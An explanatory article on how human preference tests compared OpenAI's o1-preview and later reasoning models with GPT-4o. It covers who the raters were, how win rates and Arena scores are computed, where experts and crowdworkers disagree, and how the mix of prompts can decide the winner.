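# Human preference tests of reasoning models against GPT-4o: who the raters are and what their ratings measure

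## The comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o

A human preference test compares AI language models by asking people which of two answers they like better. Developers use such tests because much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a letter to an estranged brother, has no correct answer, so a program can't mark it as it would an algebra exam. The raters, who judge the answers, may be employees, paid contractors, specialists or members of the public.

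On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and reported a human preference test comparing it with GPT-4o, the general chat model released that May. Raters favoured o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not favour it in some writing tasks.

### Reasoning models and blind comparisons

GPT-4o starts its answer as soon as it receives a prompt. A reasoning model first works through the problem in a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Users were already getting something similar from ordinary models by asking them to reason step by step. OpenAI trained the o1 models, including o1-preview, to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts and so makes similar attempts more likely. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that the model learned to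 correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. It also reported that accuracy rose with more training and with more computing spent on each answer.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the first attempt and o1-preview solved 44.6%. The finished o1, which OpenAI described that day but had not yet released, solved 74.4%. Most of the announcement's headline figures are for o1, but the preference test used the weaker o1-preview, so the votes don't show how raters would judge o1.

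OpenAI shows users only a summary of the chain of thought but charges developers for the full text. Output from o1-preview cost $60 per million tokens (short words or pieces of words), against $15 for GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The extra text also takes time to produce. A rater who compares two finished answers need not pay for that text or wait for it.

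In a pairwise preference test, the tester sends the same prompt to two models, removes the models' names, and shows both answers to a rater, preferably with left and right assigned at random. The rater votes for one answer, or declares a tie if the rules allow it. After many prompts, the tester usually reports the win rate, which is the share of comparisons a model wins, with ties either left out or counted as half a win. A tester can also score each answer separately against a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "mentions when to see a doctor".

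Preference votes raise a problem of validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects the property people take it to measure. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, presents the best-known public preference test and calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Votes measure satisfaction almost by definition, but they are indirect evidence of which model is more accurate or more capable. Anyone who uses them as such evidence has to argue that people tend to prefer the more accurate or capable model.

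### OpenAI's test of September 2024

OpenAI described its test in one paragraph and one chart. "Human trainers" saw anonymized answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to "challenging, open-ended prompts in a broad spectrum of domains" and voted for the answer they preferred. o1-preview won "by a large margin" in categories OpenAI called reasoning-heavy, such as data analysis, coding and mathematics. It did not win on "some natural language tasks", and OpenAI concluded that the model did not suit every use. The win rates appear only in the chart.

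"Not preferred" could mean either that raters clearly favored GPT-4o or that they were evenly split. But *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that raters preferred GPT-4o for prompts that asked for "personal writing".

One possible reason for the split is that a chain of thought helps where a problem has many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, while a task like writing a birthday toast has few such steps. But a pairwise vote is relative, so a model can also lose because its opponent is unusually good. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about the training of language models, thought that OpenAI had spent the preceding half-year improving its chat models in style and in training on human feedback. In *Artifacts Log 4*, Lambert (2024) read the steady rise of successive GPT-4o versions in public votes as a sign that the company had found "a major hill to climb" in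 these areas. If he is right, the writing result reflects OpenAI's improvements to GPT-4o at least as much as any weakness in o1-preview. OpenAI's data cannot separate the two explanations, since the test included no third model.

The term "human trainers" suggests that OpenAI also pays these raters to write or rank answers for training, though the company did not say so. Such raters would have had practice applying OpenAI's own idea of a good answer, which might make them more careful than casual users but also less typical in their taste.

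Hiding the models' names was a useful precaution, but raters could still see each response's length, layout and tone. o1-preview's style differed from that of other models, so a rater who had used both o1-preview and GPT-4o could sometimes have guessed which was which. No one outside OpenAI knows how often raters guessed correctly.

OpenAI's documentation still recommended GPT-4o for many tasks, especially in applications that needed quick replies or had to handle images, as Scale, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, noted at the time. OpenAI's announcement also reported better safety scores for o1-preview than for GPT-4o, but those came from separate tests, not the preference votes.

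### The first public votes

Within a week, the public had also voted on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, a website that grew out of a project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Willison (2025), a programmer who follows language models closely, visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two randomly selected anonymous models and pick their favourite. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using Bradley-Terry, a statistical method that infers strength from wins and losses.

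o1-preview entered at the top. The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena*, a news report on the first ranking, put it first in every category the site evaluated, on just under 3,000 votes, and warned that so small a sample could distort the picture. Scale recorded the scores: 1355 for o1-preview and 1324 for the GPT-4o version then running in ChatGPT. A lead of 31 points is less than it sounds. On Arena's scale it predicts that o1-preview would win about 54% of its meetings with that version of GPT-4o.

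o1-preview's first place in every Arena category and OpenAI's finding that it did not win in some language tasks can both be true. An Arena score pools votes against many opponents, so a model can lead a category without beating GPT-4o at the kind of writing OpenAI tested. The Arena also used different categories from OpenAI's, and its visitors brought their own prompts, many of which may not have been "challenging". The 3,000 votes were spread over several categories, so each category's score has a wide margin of error.

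Lambert advised wider error bars than the site displayed. He was also surprised that o1-preview came first, because he thought style mattered a great deal in Arena votes and o1-preview was "an outlier in style". If he was right about its style, voters were rewarding something else, most likely better answers. This was one informed observer's impression of a few thousand votes, and he did not measure style.

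o1-preview had lost its lead by November 2024, when Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* reported that ChatGPT's GPT-4o version of 3 September was in joint first place with a new Google model, whose score of 1,344 was above o1-preview's. By April 2025 o1-preview's score had fallen 20 points, to 1,335 on 33,182 votes, according to a copy of the Arena table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Part of the drop may come from the way Arena re-estimates all scores together as new models join, and part is probably because the early ranking rested on so few votes.

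### Which GPT-4o

By September 2024 several models were called GPT-4o, and the results of the preference tests depend on which one the raters saw. The evidence on this comes from a second test that OpenAI published on the same day. OpenAI (2024) used "the same methodology" to compare GPT-4o with o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. Raters again preferred the reasoning model in reasoning-heavy domains but not in language-focused ones. The text refers only to GPT-4o, but the chart is titled "Human preference evaluation vs chatgpt-4o-latest".

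The label chatgpt-4o-latest is an alias, a fixed name that points to a changing model. Developers who requested it received whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time, an option Willison dates to August 2024. OpenAI described it, in a phrase quoted by Digital Trends, as a "dynamic model continuously updated" to match ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page for developers lists no dated snapshots (frozen copies that a researcher could use later), and OpenAI has since marked the alias as deprecated. An outsider therefore could not be sure of repeating the o1-mini test against the same model. Because the two tests shared a method, o1-preview was probably also compared with chatgpt-4o-latest, but OpenAI wrote only "GPT-4o" when describing that test.

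The differences between versions were not small. In August 2024 Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* relayed Arena's finding that the newest ChatGPT version had gained more than 30 points in coding over the GPT-4o of May. The April 2025 table on Hugging Face shows how far the name eventually stretched:

| Model | Arena score, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, developers' version of August 2024 | 1,265 |
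| GPT-4o, original version of May 2024 | 1,285 |
| o1-preview | 1,335 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest, January 2025 | 1,375 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest, March 2025 | 1,406 |

On these scores, o1-preview should beat the August 2024 developers' version of GPT-4o about 60% of the time and lose to the March 2025 version about 60% of the time. So whether people prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o depends on the version of GPT-4o. OpenAI was later more careful to identify the version. The notes to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) specify that its GPT-4o results are for the most recent version in ChatGPT as of August 2025.

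### From votes to errors

When OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, it had human raters compare the model with another reasoning model, its predecessor o1-mini, instead of GPT-4o. The raters were also different, and OpenAI described them as "external expert testers". They preferred o3-mini's answers 56% of the time and saw 39% fewer major errors in its answers to difficult real-world questions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's charts showed that raters preferred o3-mini both in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and outside it, with the larger margin in STEM. They also preferred it under what the chart called time constraints.

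OpenAI did not explain whether that time limit applied to the model or the rater. A limit on the model would count against slow answers, while a limit on the rater would count against answers that take long to read and check. o3-mini was faster than o1-mini in ordinary use, with an average response time of 7.7 seconds against 10.16.

When OpenAI announced o3 on 16 April 2025, the text no longer mentioned the preference vote. The main finding in OpenAI (2025) was that external experts judged o3 to make 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and to do especially well in programming, business and consulting, and creative ideation. The experts also rated o3 and the smaller o4-mini as better than their predecessors at following instructions, and found their answers more useful and easier to verify. OpenAI gave no figures for those ratings.

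The company gave no reason for moving from votes to errors. It may have done so because a 39% reduction makes a better headline than a 56% win rate, but there are better reasons. A vote reflects tone, layout and length as well as correctness, whereas an error count comes closer to measuring whether a model gets hard things right, which is the selling point of a reasoning model. Experts make such a count possible, because a lay rater often cannot tell a major error from a confident correct statement.

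The 39% reduction in major errors could by itself explain o3-mini's 56% win rate over o1-mini, depending on how often o1-mini made such errors. Suppose raters always chose the answer without a major error, and chose at random when both answers or neither had one. The win rate for o3-mini would then be 50% plus half the difference between the two models' error rates. If o1-mini made major errors on 31% of the questions and o3-mini on about 19%, the predicted win rate would be 56%, matching the reported figure. But if o1-mini's error rate was 10%, the predicted win rate would be only 52%, and something else must explain the other four percentage points. OpenAI's text does not give the underlying error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts were voting for accuracy.

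In August 2025, OpenAI again reported a human preference test, for GPT-5 pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation on each answer. It said that external experts preferred GPT-5 pro to the ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time and found 22% fewer major errors. This time the company gave a sample size, over 1,000 "economically valuable, real-world reasoning prompts".

### What OpenAI did not publish

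OpenAI did not publish how many raters or prompts it used in the tests of o1-preview, o1-mini, o3-mini and o3, or how it chose them. "Expert" might mean that a rater had a doctorate, worked in the field or had passed a quiz. "Challenging" prompts might have been hard for people or for GPT-4o. If staff had picked prompts on which GPT-4o tended to fail, the test would have favoured the other model.

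OpenAI also did not publish the instructions to raters, which can determine what a vote means. A rater told to check every calculation is judging something different from a rater told to go with a first impression. OpenAI gave more detail about another pairwise test in the system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied the model. In that test, people read two political messages as if they had seen both on social media and chose the more persuasive one, so the votes measure persuasiveness. The votes in the main preference test show only which answer a trainer preferred, and no one outside the company knows on what grounds.

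The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. If the new model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 30, its win rate is 64% when ties are excluded and 60% when each tie counts as half a win. If only outright wins count, the rate is 45%, which looks like a loss. OpenAI did not state how it counted ties, and it may not have allowed them.

The text of the four announcements also gives no margin of error. This is a serious omission for o3-mini, because 56% is close to an even split. With 100 independent votes, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 66%, so the result would be compatible with no preference. With 1,000 votes, it would run from about 53% to 59%. The 67.8% for GPT-5 pro is stronger evidence of a preference, since with 1,000 independent votes its interval would be well above 50%.

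Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests or judge how far to rely on them, though this does not show that the results were wrong. The pattern reported in September 2024, with o1-preview strong in mathematics and code and weaker in personal writing, is plausible, and a company that wanted only to advertise would be unlikely to have reported the weaker result.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the tests that followed

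OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had first replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back after some paying customers complained. According to OpenAI (2026), these customers wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". This is informal evidence of a preference, and it agrees with the 2024 writing result. Because it came from people who knew which model they were using and cared enough to complain, it shows that some users were attached to GPT-4o but not how common that attachment was.

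When OpenAI announced the final withdrawal on 29 January, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure is also a poor measure of preference, because GPT-5 had been the default since August and staying with a default takes much less effort than comparing two answers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. The February change did not affect developers using the model through OpenAI's API.

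o1-preview has aged just as fast. The research group behind Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page, which combines many benchmarks into one index, ranked it second of 71 models at its release and now ranks it 151st of 247.

OpenAI's recent releases come with several kinds of human judgment, including blind votes. For GPT-5, the company reported the expert comparison of GPT-5 pro alongside a health benchmark that scores responses against physician-defined criteria, without comparing them to another model's. OpenAI also compared the model with human experts on tasks from more than 40 occupations, and reported that it matched or outperformed them in roughly half the cases.

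OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra includes testimonials from named customers. Niko Grupen, head of applied research at the legal AI company Harvey, calls the model "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street writes that its code needs less iteration to reach production quality. Unlike the 2024 test, these testimonials identify the judges and are based on real work. But the judges knew which model they were evaluating, and OpenAI chose which testimonials to publish.

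## How raters are chosen and how much the choice matters

OpenAI did not describe the "human trainers" who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o, though in 2022 it described an earlier group of raters in detail, and other organisations have since described theirs. Raters come from five main sources: trainers who work for an AI developer, online workers who pass a screening test, professionals with credentials, panels balanced by age and other traits, and volunteers on public websites. Each source leaves some people out, which matters more for some uses of the votes than for others.

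### The raters behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Raters ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a site for freelance work, and through Scale.

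Candidates had to pass a screening test. They flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked answers by quality, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its own researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. It looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective.

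A candidate may disagree with a researcher because they are careless or because they have a different idea of a good answer. Screening candidates for agreement excludes both, so the remaining raters are likely to share more of the researchers' taste than the public does.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI acknowledged that the group did not represent the people who would use the model. It did not publish the rate of pay, though 17 of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair.

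OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They were to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and OpenAI suspected this was because raters were told to reward humility about what one knows.

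These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same two firms without a screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not lead to higher agreement, although the two groups may have judged different material. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one rater, so there was no way to tell whether a second rater would have disagreed.

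### OpenAI's trainers since 2022

OpenAI has published much less about its later raters. The fullest account is a recording of an event for its expert trainers, which OpenAI (2024) posted in July 2024, two months before the o1-preview test. The panel included a microbiology professor, an engineer and a psychiatrist. OpenAI recruited trainers partly through personal contact. The engineer had known the head of the programme for a long time, and the professor joined after an email from her. People whose profile suited a project answered screening questions and then took assessments. Those who passed had an onboarding meeting, a group chat and office hours with OpenAI staff. The company called the pay "more than competitive" but gave no figure.

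Many of the smaller projects used between five and fifteen trainers. Spencer Papay, who managed the quality of their work, said a great trainer gives thoughtful answers and understands OpenAI's mission and products. A programme built this way will miss people without specialist training, people outside its members' networks and, probably, people who dislike AI. Papay also said OpenAI wanted to start recruiting more people from the humanities. OpenAI has not said whether this programme supplied the raters for o1-preview. If it did, few of them may have been professional writers, even though writing was where the model did not beat GPT-4o.

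OpenAI also still buys human judgment from outside firms. An OpenAI job advertisement for its Human Data team describes working with external vendors and AI trainers. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and a partner, Handshake AI, had asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. OpenAI has published no pass marks or agreement rates for these newer groups that could be compared with those from 2022.

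### When the same people train and judge

At the 2024 event, the programme's head described the trainers' work as both data annotation and model evaluation. According to the Human Data advertisement, the team likewise turns human judgments into training datasets and evaluations. Another OpenAI advertisement, for a post on the personality of AI agents, lists improving reward models and collecting preference data from experts and trainers among the duties.

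This creates a risk of circularity. Suppose a team of raters likes answers that open with a short summary. A model trained on their votes will learn to open with one, and the same raters will then prefer it to its predecessor. Their votes would show that the training had fitted the model to their taste, but not that anyone else would like the result.

In 2022, OpenAI tested whether its results depended on which raters it had chosen. A second group of raters, who were not screened and had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as clearly as the original raters did. OpenAI also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on the votes of four groups at a time. These models predicted the votes of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and the votes of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. The small difference suggests that the models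 had learned little that was specific to individual raters.

The check could not detect preferences that all the raters shared, because both groups came from the same firms. It also could not easily detect preferences the raters had learned from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the model was also learning the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, because they wrote the raters' instructions and settled the edge cases.

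Circularity may have helped GPT-4o in the o1-preview test. If Lambert was right that OpenAI had spent months using human feedback to improve its chat models' style, and if the trainers who voted had also given that feedback, then OpenAI had already tuned GPT-4o to their taste. The advantage would be largest in personal writing, where there is no correct answer to outweigh taste. This is conjecture, but OpenAI could have tested it with a second panel that had no part in training, like the one it hired in 2022.

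### Crowdworkers and professionals

University researchers rarely have a permanent staff of trainers, so many use crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks on online platforms. These workers are screened mostly for carelessness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which collected preferences about how chatbots use what they remember, excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The remaining 821 came from 87 people. The instructions were looser than OpenAI's. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive and were not told that a more personalised one was better.

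A newer worry is that crowdworkers may hand the task to a chatbot. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers recruited 165 Americans to label texts from earlier studies, disabled copying and pasting, and added checks for bots. Even so, language models agreed with the other human raters more than the crowdworkers did. Crowdwork platforms also reach only people willing to do small online tasks for the pay offered.

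Professionals go through a much stricter selection. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations. Experts needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management, and they averaged 14 years' experience. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. These criteria exclude junior staff, people who never managed anyone, and manual trades. OpenAI then found additional experts to grade the work. They ranked unlabelled pieces from their own occupation and wrote their reasons, which took over an hour per comparison. The paper describes the experts as well compensated but gives no rate. Researchers have recruited practising attorneys and clinicians for narrower tests in law and medicine.

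Pairs of GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time, slightly less than InstructGPT's contractors. Graders with professional credentials clearly still disagree, but the comparison doesn't show that expertise is useless, because GDPval's tasks were far harder.

### Balanced panels and volunteers

To measure public preference, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for the HUMAINE project. They set quotas for 22 groups defined by country combined with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants earned £9 an hour. Each chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns before picking a winner or declaring a tie. A language model checked for lazy or manipulative messages, and participants were removed after three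 warnings. Fewer than 1.6% were removed.

Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank among the 28 models, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did best with older participants. A panel of mostly young people would therefore have ranked the models differently.

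Because participants picked their own topics, part of the age gap may come from what people asked rather than how they judged the answers. Petrova and colleagues did not balance the panel by education or income. Even with quotas, older people who sign up for paid online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and makes its money by supplying such panels. The company therefore benefits from a finding that the panel matters, though it has released the data for others to check.

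Volunteers cost less and come in greater numbers. Arena takes whoever visits, and so does compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes since October 2024. Visitors need no account and receive no payment, and the site keeps almost no information about them, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the population. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills programme expects to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Some votes may therefore come from pupils doing a set exercise, although the site's developers describe the votes as spontaneous. Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection affects their ranking, which they call indicative.

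Groups disagree in Arena's data as well. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) estimates how often two groups drawn from Arena's votes would prefer different models in the same pairing, and reports substantial variation.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

To isolate the effect of the raters, a researcher needs two groups that judge the same answers. The public dataset MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, with each pair rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used it to measure how much the result depends on who the raters are.

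Two experts and two crowdworkers rated each item. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so the "expert verdict" on those items would depend on a rule for breaking ties. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% of items under one rule and 29.8% under another. Jha therefore based the main analysis on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Even on these items, the groups gave different labels (first answer better, second answer better or a tie) 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Items where both pairs agree are probably easier, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum.

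However, the six models ranked in the same order whether Jha scored them by expert votes or by crowd votes. A second dataset, MT-Bench, showed the same pattern. Its creators and the experts they recruited had both rated 246 items on which each group was unanimous within itself. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%, but they also ranked six models identically.

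Both results can hold because most of the disagreements cancel out. If only the experts favour a model on one prompt and only the crowd favours it on another, its average barely changes. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places only if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the pair with the largest gap, 11 points, was very unlikely to swap. The pair with the smallest gap, 0.8 points, had a 38% chance of swapping but kept its order.

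Adding models to a ranking narrows the gaps. Jha calculated what would happen if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

With ten models, each of the nine neighbouring pairs has about a 20% chance of swapping, so the chance that all nine keep their order is only about 14%. Public leaderboards often rank many more models. The identical rankings of six models are therefore due in good part to luck and to wide gaps between the models.

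The 0.86 figure is less alarming than it looks because even a single swap between two nearly equal models counts toward it. It also depends on the assumption that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which Jha could check against only six models. MultiPref has only two experts per item, so one pair of experts cannot be compared with another. Some of the 9.2% may therefore be ordinary variation between any two pairs of people rather than a difference between experts and the crowd.

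If different people had rated o1-preview and GPT-4o, a shift of two or three points would not have overturned a win "by a large margin" in mathematics, but it could have changed the winner in a category where the votes were nearly even. Developers who train a reward model, and anyone else who uses the votes individually, can't rely on the averages being stable, because individual votes can differ between raters even when the averages barely change.

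### LLM judges and the crowd

Many developers now replace some human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that compares the answers. They usually justify this by reporting how often the judge agrees with humans. Jha examined which humans the judges agree with, testing three freely downloadable models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family.

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. On items where the two groups differed, the judge with the largest gap agreed with the crowdworkers 46% of the time, with the experts 34% and with neither 20%. The effect is fragile, because one Qwen model did not clearly show it in a first run with half as many items, and under Jha's planned main analysis the gap for two of the judges could be zero. Jha suggests that developers may train such models largely on crowdworkers'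 preferences, but had no information about the training data to test this.

The choice of rater also mattered less than how Jha ran the judges. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge reported its choice, that judge agreed with its earlier verdicts just 47% of the time.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. The models' ratings were closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' were. But the raters answered narrow questions, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, and the models received worked examples. An LLM judge may well agree more with experts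 when told what to look for, and more with popular taste when asked only which answer is better.

### The rankings of individual users

Even a perfectly balanced panel produces an average that perhaps no individual shares. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an early set of Arena votes from 13,383 users and ranked the models separately for each of the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. It then measured how each person's ranking correlated with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts scores after each contest. With the Bradley-Terry model it was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. *Personalized Benchmarking* concludes that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" as a guide to choosing a model.

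Each user supplied too little data to support that conclusion. These users averaged 59 queries each, spread over 20 models, so a typical model appeared about six times in one person's record. Suppose a user has a 70% chance of preferring a certain model in any contest. That model will still win three or fewer of six contests about a quarter of the time. Users with identical tastes would therefore end up with visibly different personal rankings.

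The large gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also points to noise, because both figures come from the same votes by the same people. Bradley-Terry estimates are unreliable when a model has few contests. A model that has won its only two contests, for example, gets an infinite strength. A personal Elo rating uses only that person's votes and starts every model from the same score, so it cannot draw on the aggregate. This contradicts Gârbacea and colleagues' alternative explanation, that Elo hides individual taste by smoothing it towards the aggregate. A correlation of 0.43 from so few votes is compatible with a good deal of agreement.

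Their attempt to predict individual Elo rankings gives better evidence for personal taste. Using the topics a person asked about and the style of the queries, they predicted these rankings with 35% less error than by assuming that everyone shared the average. But the test covered only 18 users, and they chose the predictor's design by its results on the same 18. Splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two halves gave similar rankings would have shown how much of the variation was stable.

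### Error or real difference

You can't tell from an agreement rate alone why people disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time. This could happen if every prompt had one better answer and each rater found it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two raters would agree when both were right or both were wrong, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73, which makes *p* about 0.84. Two raters picked at random would also agree 73% of the time if nobody made mistakes but, on each prompt, 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other.

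If raters disagree because some make mistakes, a tester should hire more careful raters or collect more votes per item, and the majority will usually be right. If they disagree because they want different things, extra votes only measure the split more precisely, and the majority vote hides what the minority wanted.

Asking the same person twice is one way to tell error from taste. Raters would agree with themselves only 73% of the time if their disagreements with each other were all error, and always if they were all taste. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some participants may have switched to calling the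 answers equal. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individual raters being inconsistent, especially when two answers are close in quality.

Kumar and colleagues' work also supports the error account, at least for crowdworkers. Experts agreed well with one another on behaviour visible in the text, such as giving practical advice, and poorly on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of someone's feelings. The language models' agreement with the experts followed much the same pattern, but the crowdworkers' agreement with them hardly did, as one would expect if crowdworkers were missing signs that a trained reader notices.

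Random error does not easily explain HUMAINE's age gap. Careless voting would blur the ranking in every age group, but it would not make young people in two countries favour the same model while older people in both ranked it lower. Experts can also differ for good reasons. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists who scored business proposals. An unmodified language model matched one specialist's exact scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. Giving a model the specialists' own written criteria mostly made it worse at matching their scores. The researchers interpret the differences as real diversity in professional judgment, based partly on knowledge that experts cannot put into words. Some of the spread could also come from how harshly each specialist scores, and they note that experts change their scores over time.

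How much of the disagreement between raters comes from error and how much from taste probably depends on the prompt. If two people disagree about which proof is correct, at least one is wrong, and a mathematician's vote should count for more than a layperson's. When the prompt asks for a wedding speech, both may be right about what they would like to hear, and the best rater is someone similar to the person who will give it. OpenAI's 2024 announcement mentions only trainers as raters for both mathematics and writing, though they were a more natural choice for mathematics.

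## Which prompts are used and where reasoning models win

OpenAI's raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o on some kinds of prompts but not others. When such results are combined into a single win rate, the number of prompts of each kind can determine which model wins.

### How the mix decides the winner

An overall win rate is a weighted average. Each type of prompt contributes its own win rate multiplied by its share of the prompts. Suppose a reasoning model meets a chat model in two tests, with the same raters and the same win rate for each type of prompt. The numbers here are invented:

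| Type of prompt | Reasoning model's win rate | Share of test A | Share of test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| General questions | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Personal writing | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall win rate** | | **60%** | **48%** |

The reasoning model wins test A and loses test B, although both tests use the same models and raters. Its win rate is 70% in mathematics and coding and 40% in writing, so it loses overall when writing prompts are more than twice as common as mathematics and coding prompts combined. General questions split evenly, so they pull the average towards 50% but can't change the winner.

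OpenAI avoided part of this problem by reporting its results by domain, but each domain still mixes different kinds of prompts. Coding prompts can involve finding a bug in a thousand lines of code or explaining what a loop does, and a reasoning model may have an advantage only in finding the bug.

Preference tests differ widely in their mix of prompts. About 28% of Arena's prompts concern software, according to *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published when the site was called LMArena. Scale AI runs a rival ranking, Showdown, in which users of its chat application occasionally compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. Coding makes up 12.4% of Showdown's prompts and reasoning tasks make up 4.0%, according to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

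### Written, sampled and filtered prompts

Some testers have people write new prompts for the test, which lets them cover rare but important tasks and avoid questions that were in the models' training data. But the results then depend on what the writers consider a good question. For example, someone told to write a challenging prompt will probably think of a puzzle before a tactful email to a landlord.

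Other testers sample prompts from ordinary use, as Arena does. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, classified the topics of the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% concerned software development or AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Another 205 asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular trick question for language models. Visitors to a comparison site often come to test the models, so even sampled prompts differ from what they would ask at work.

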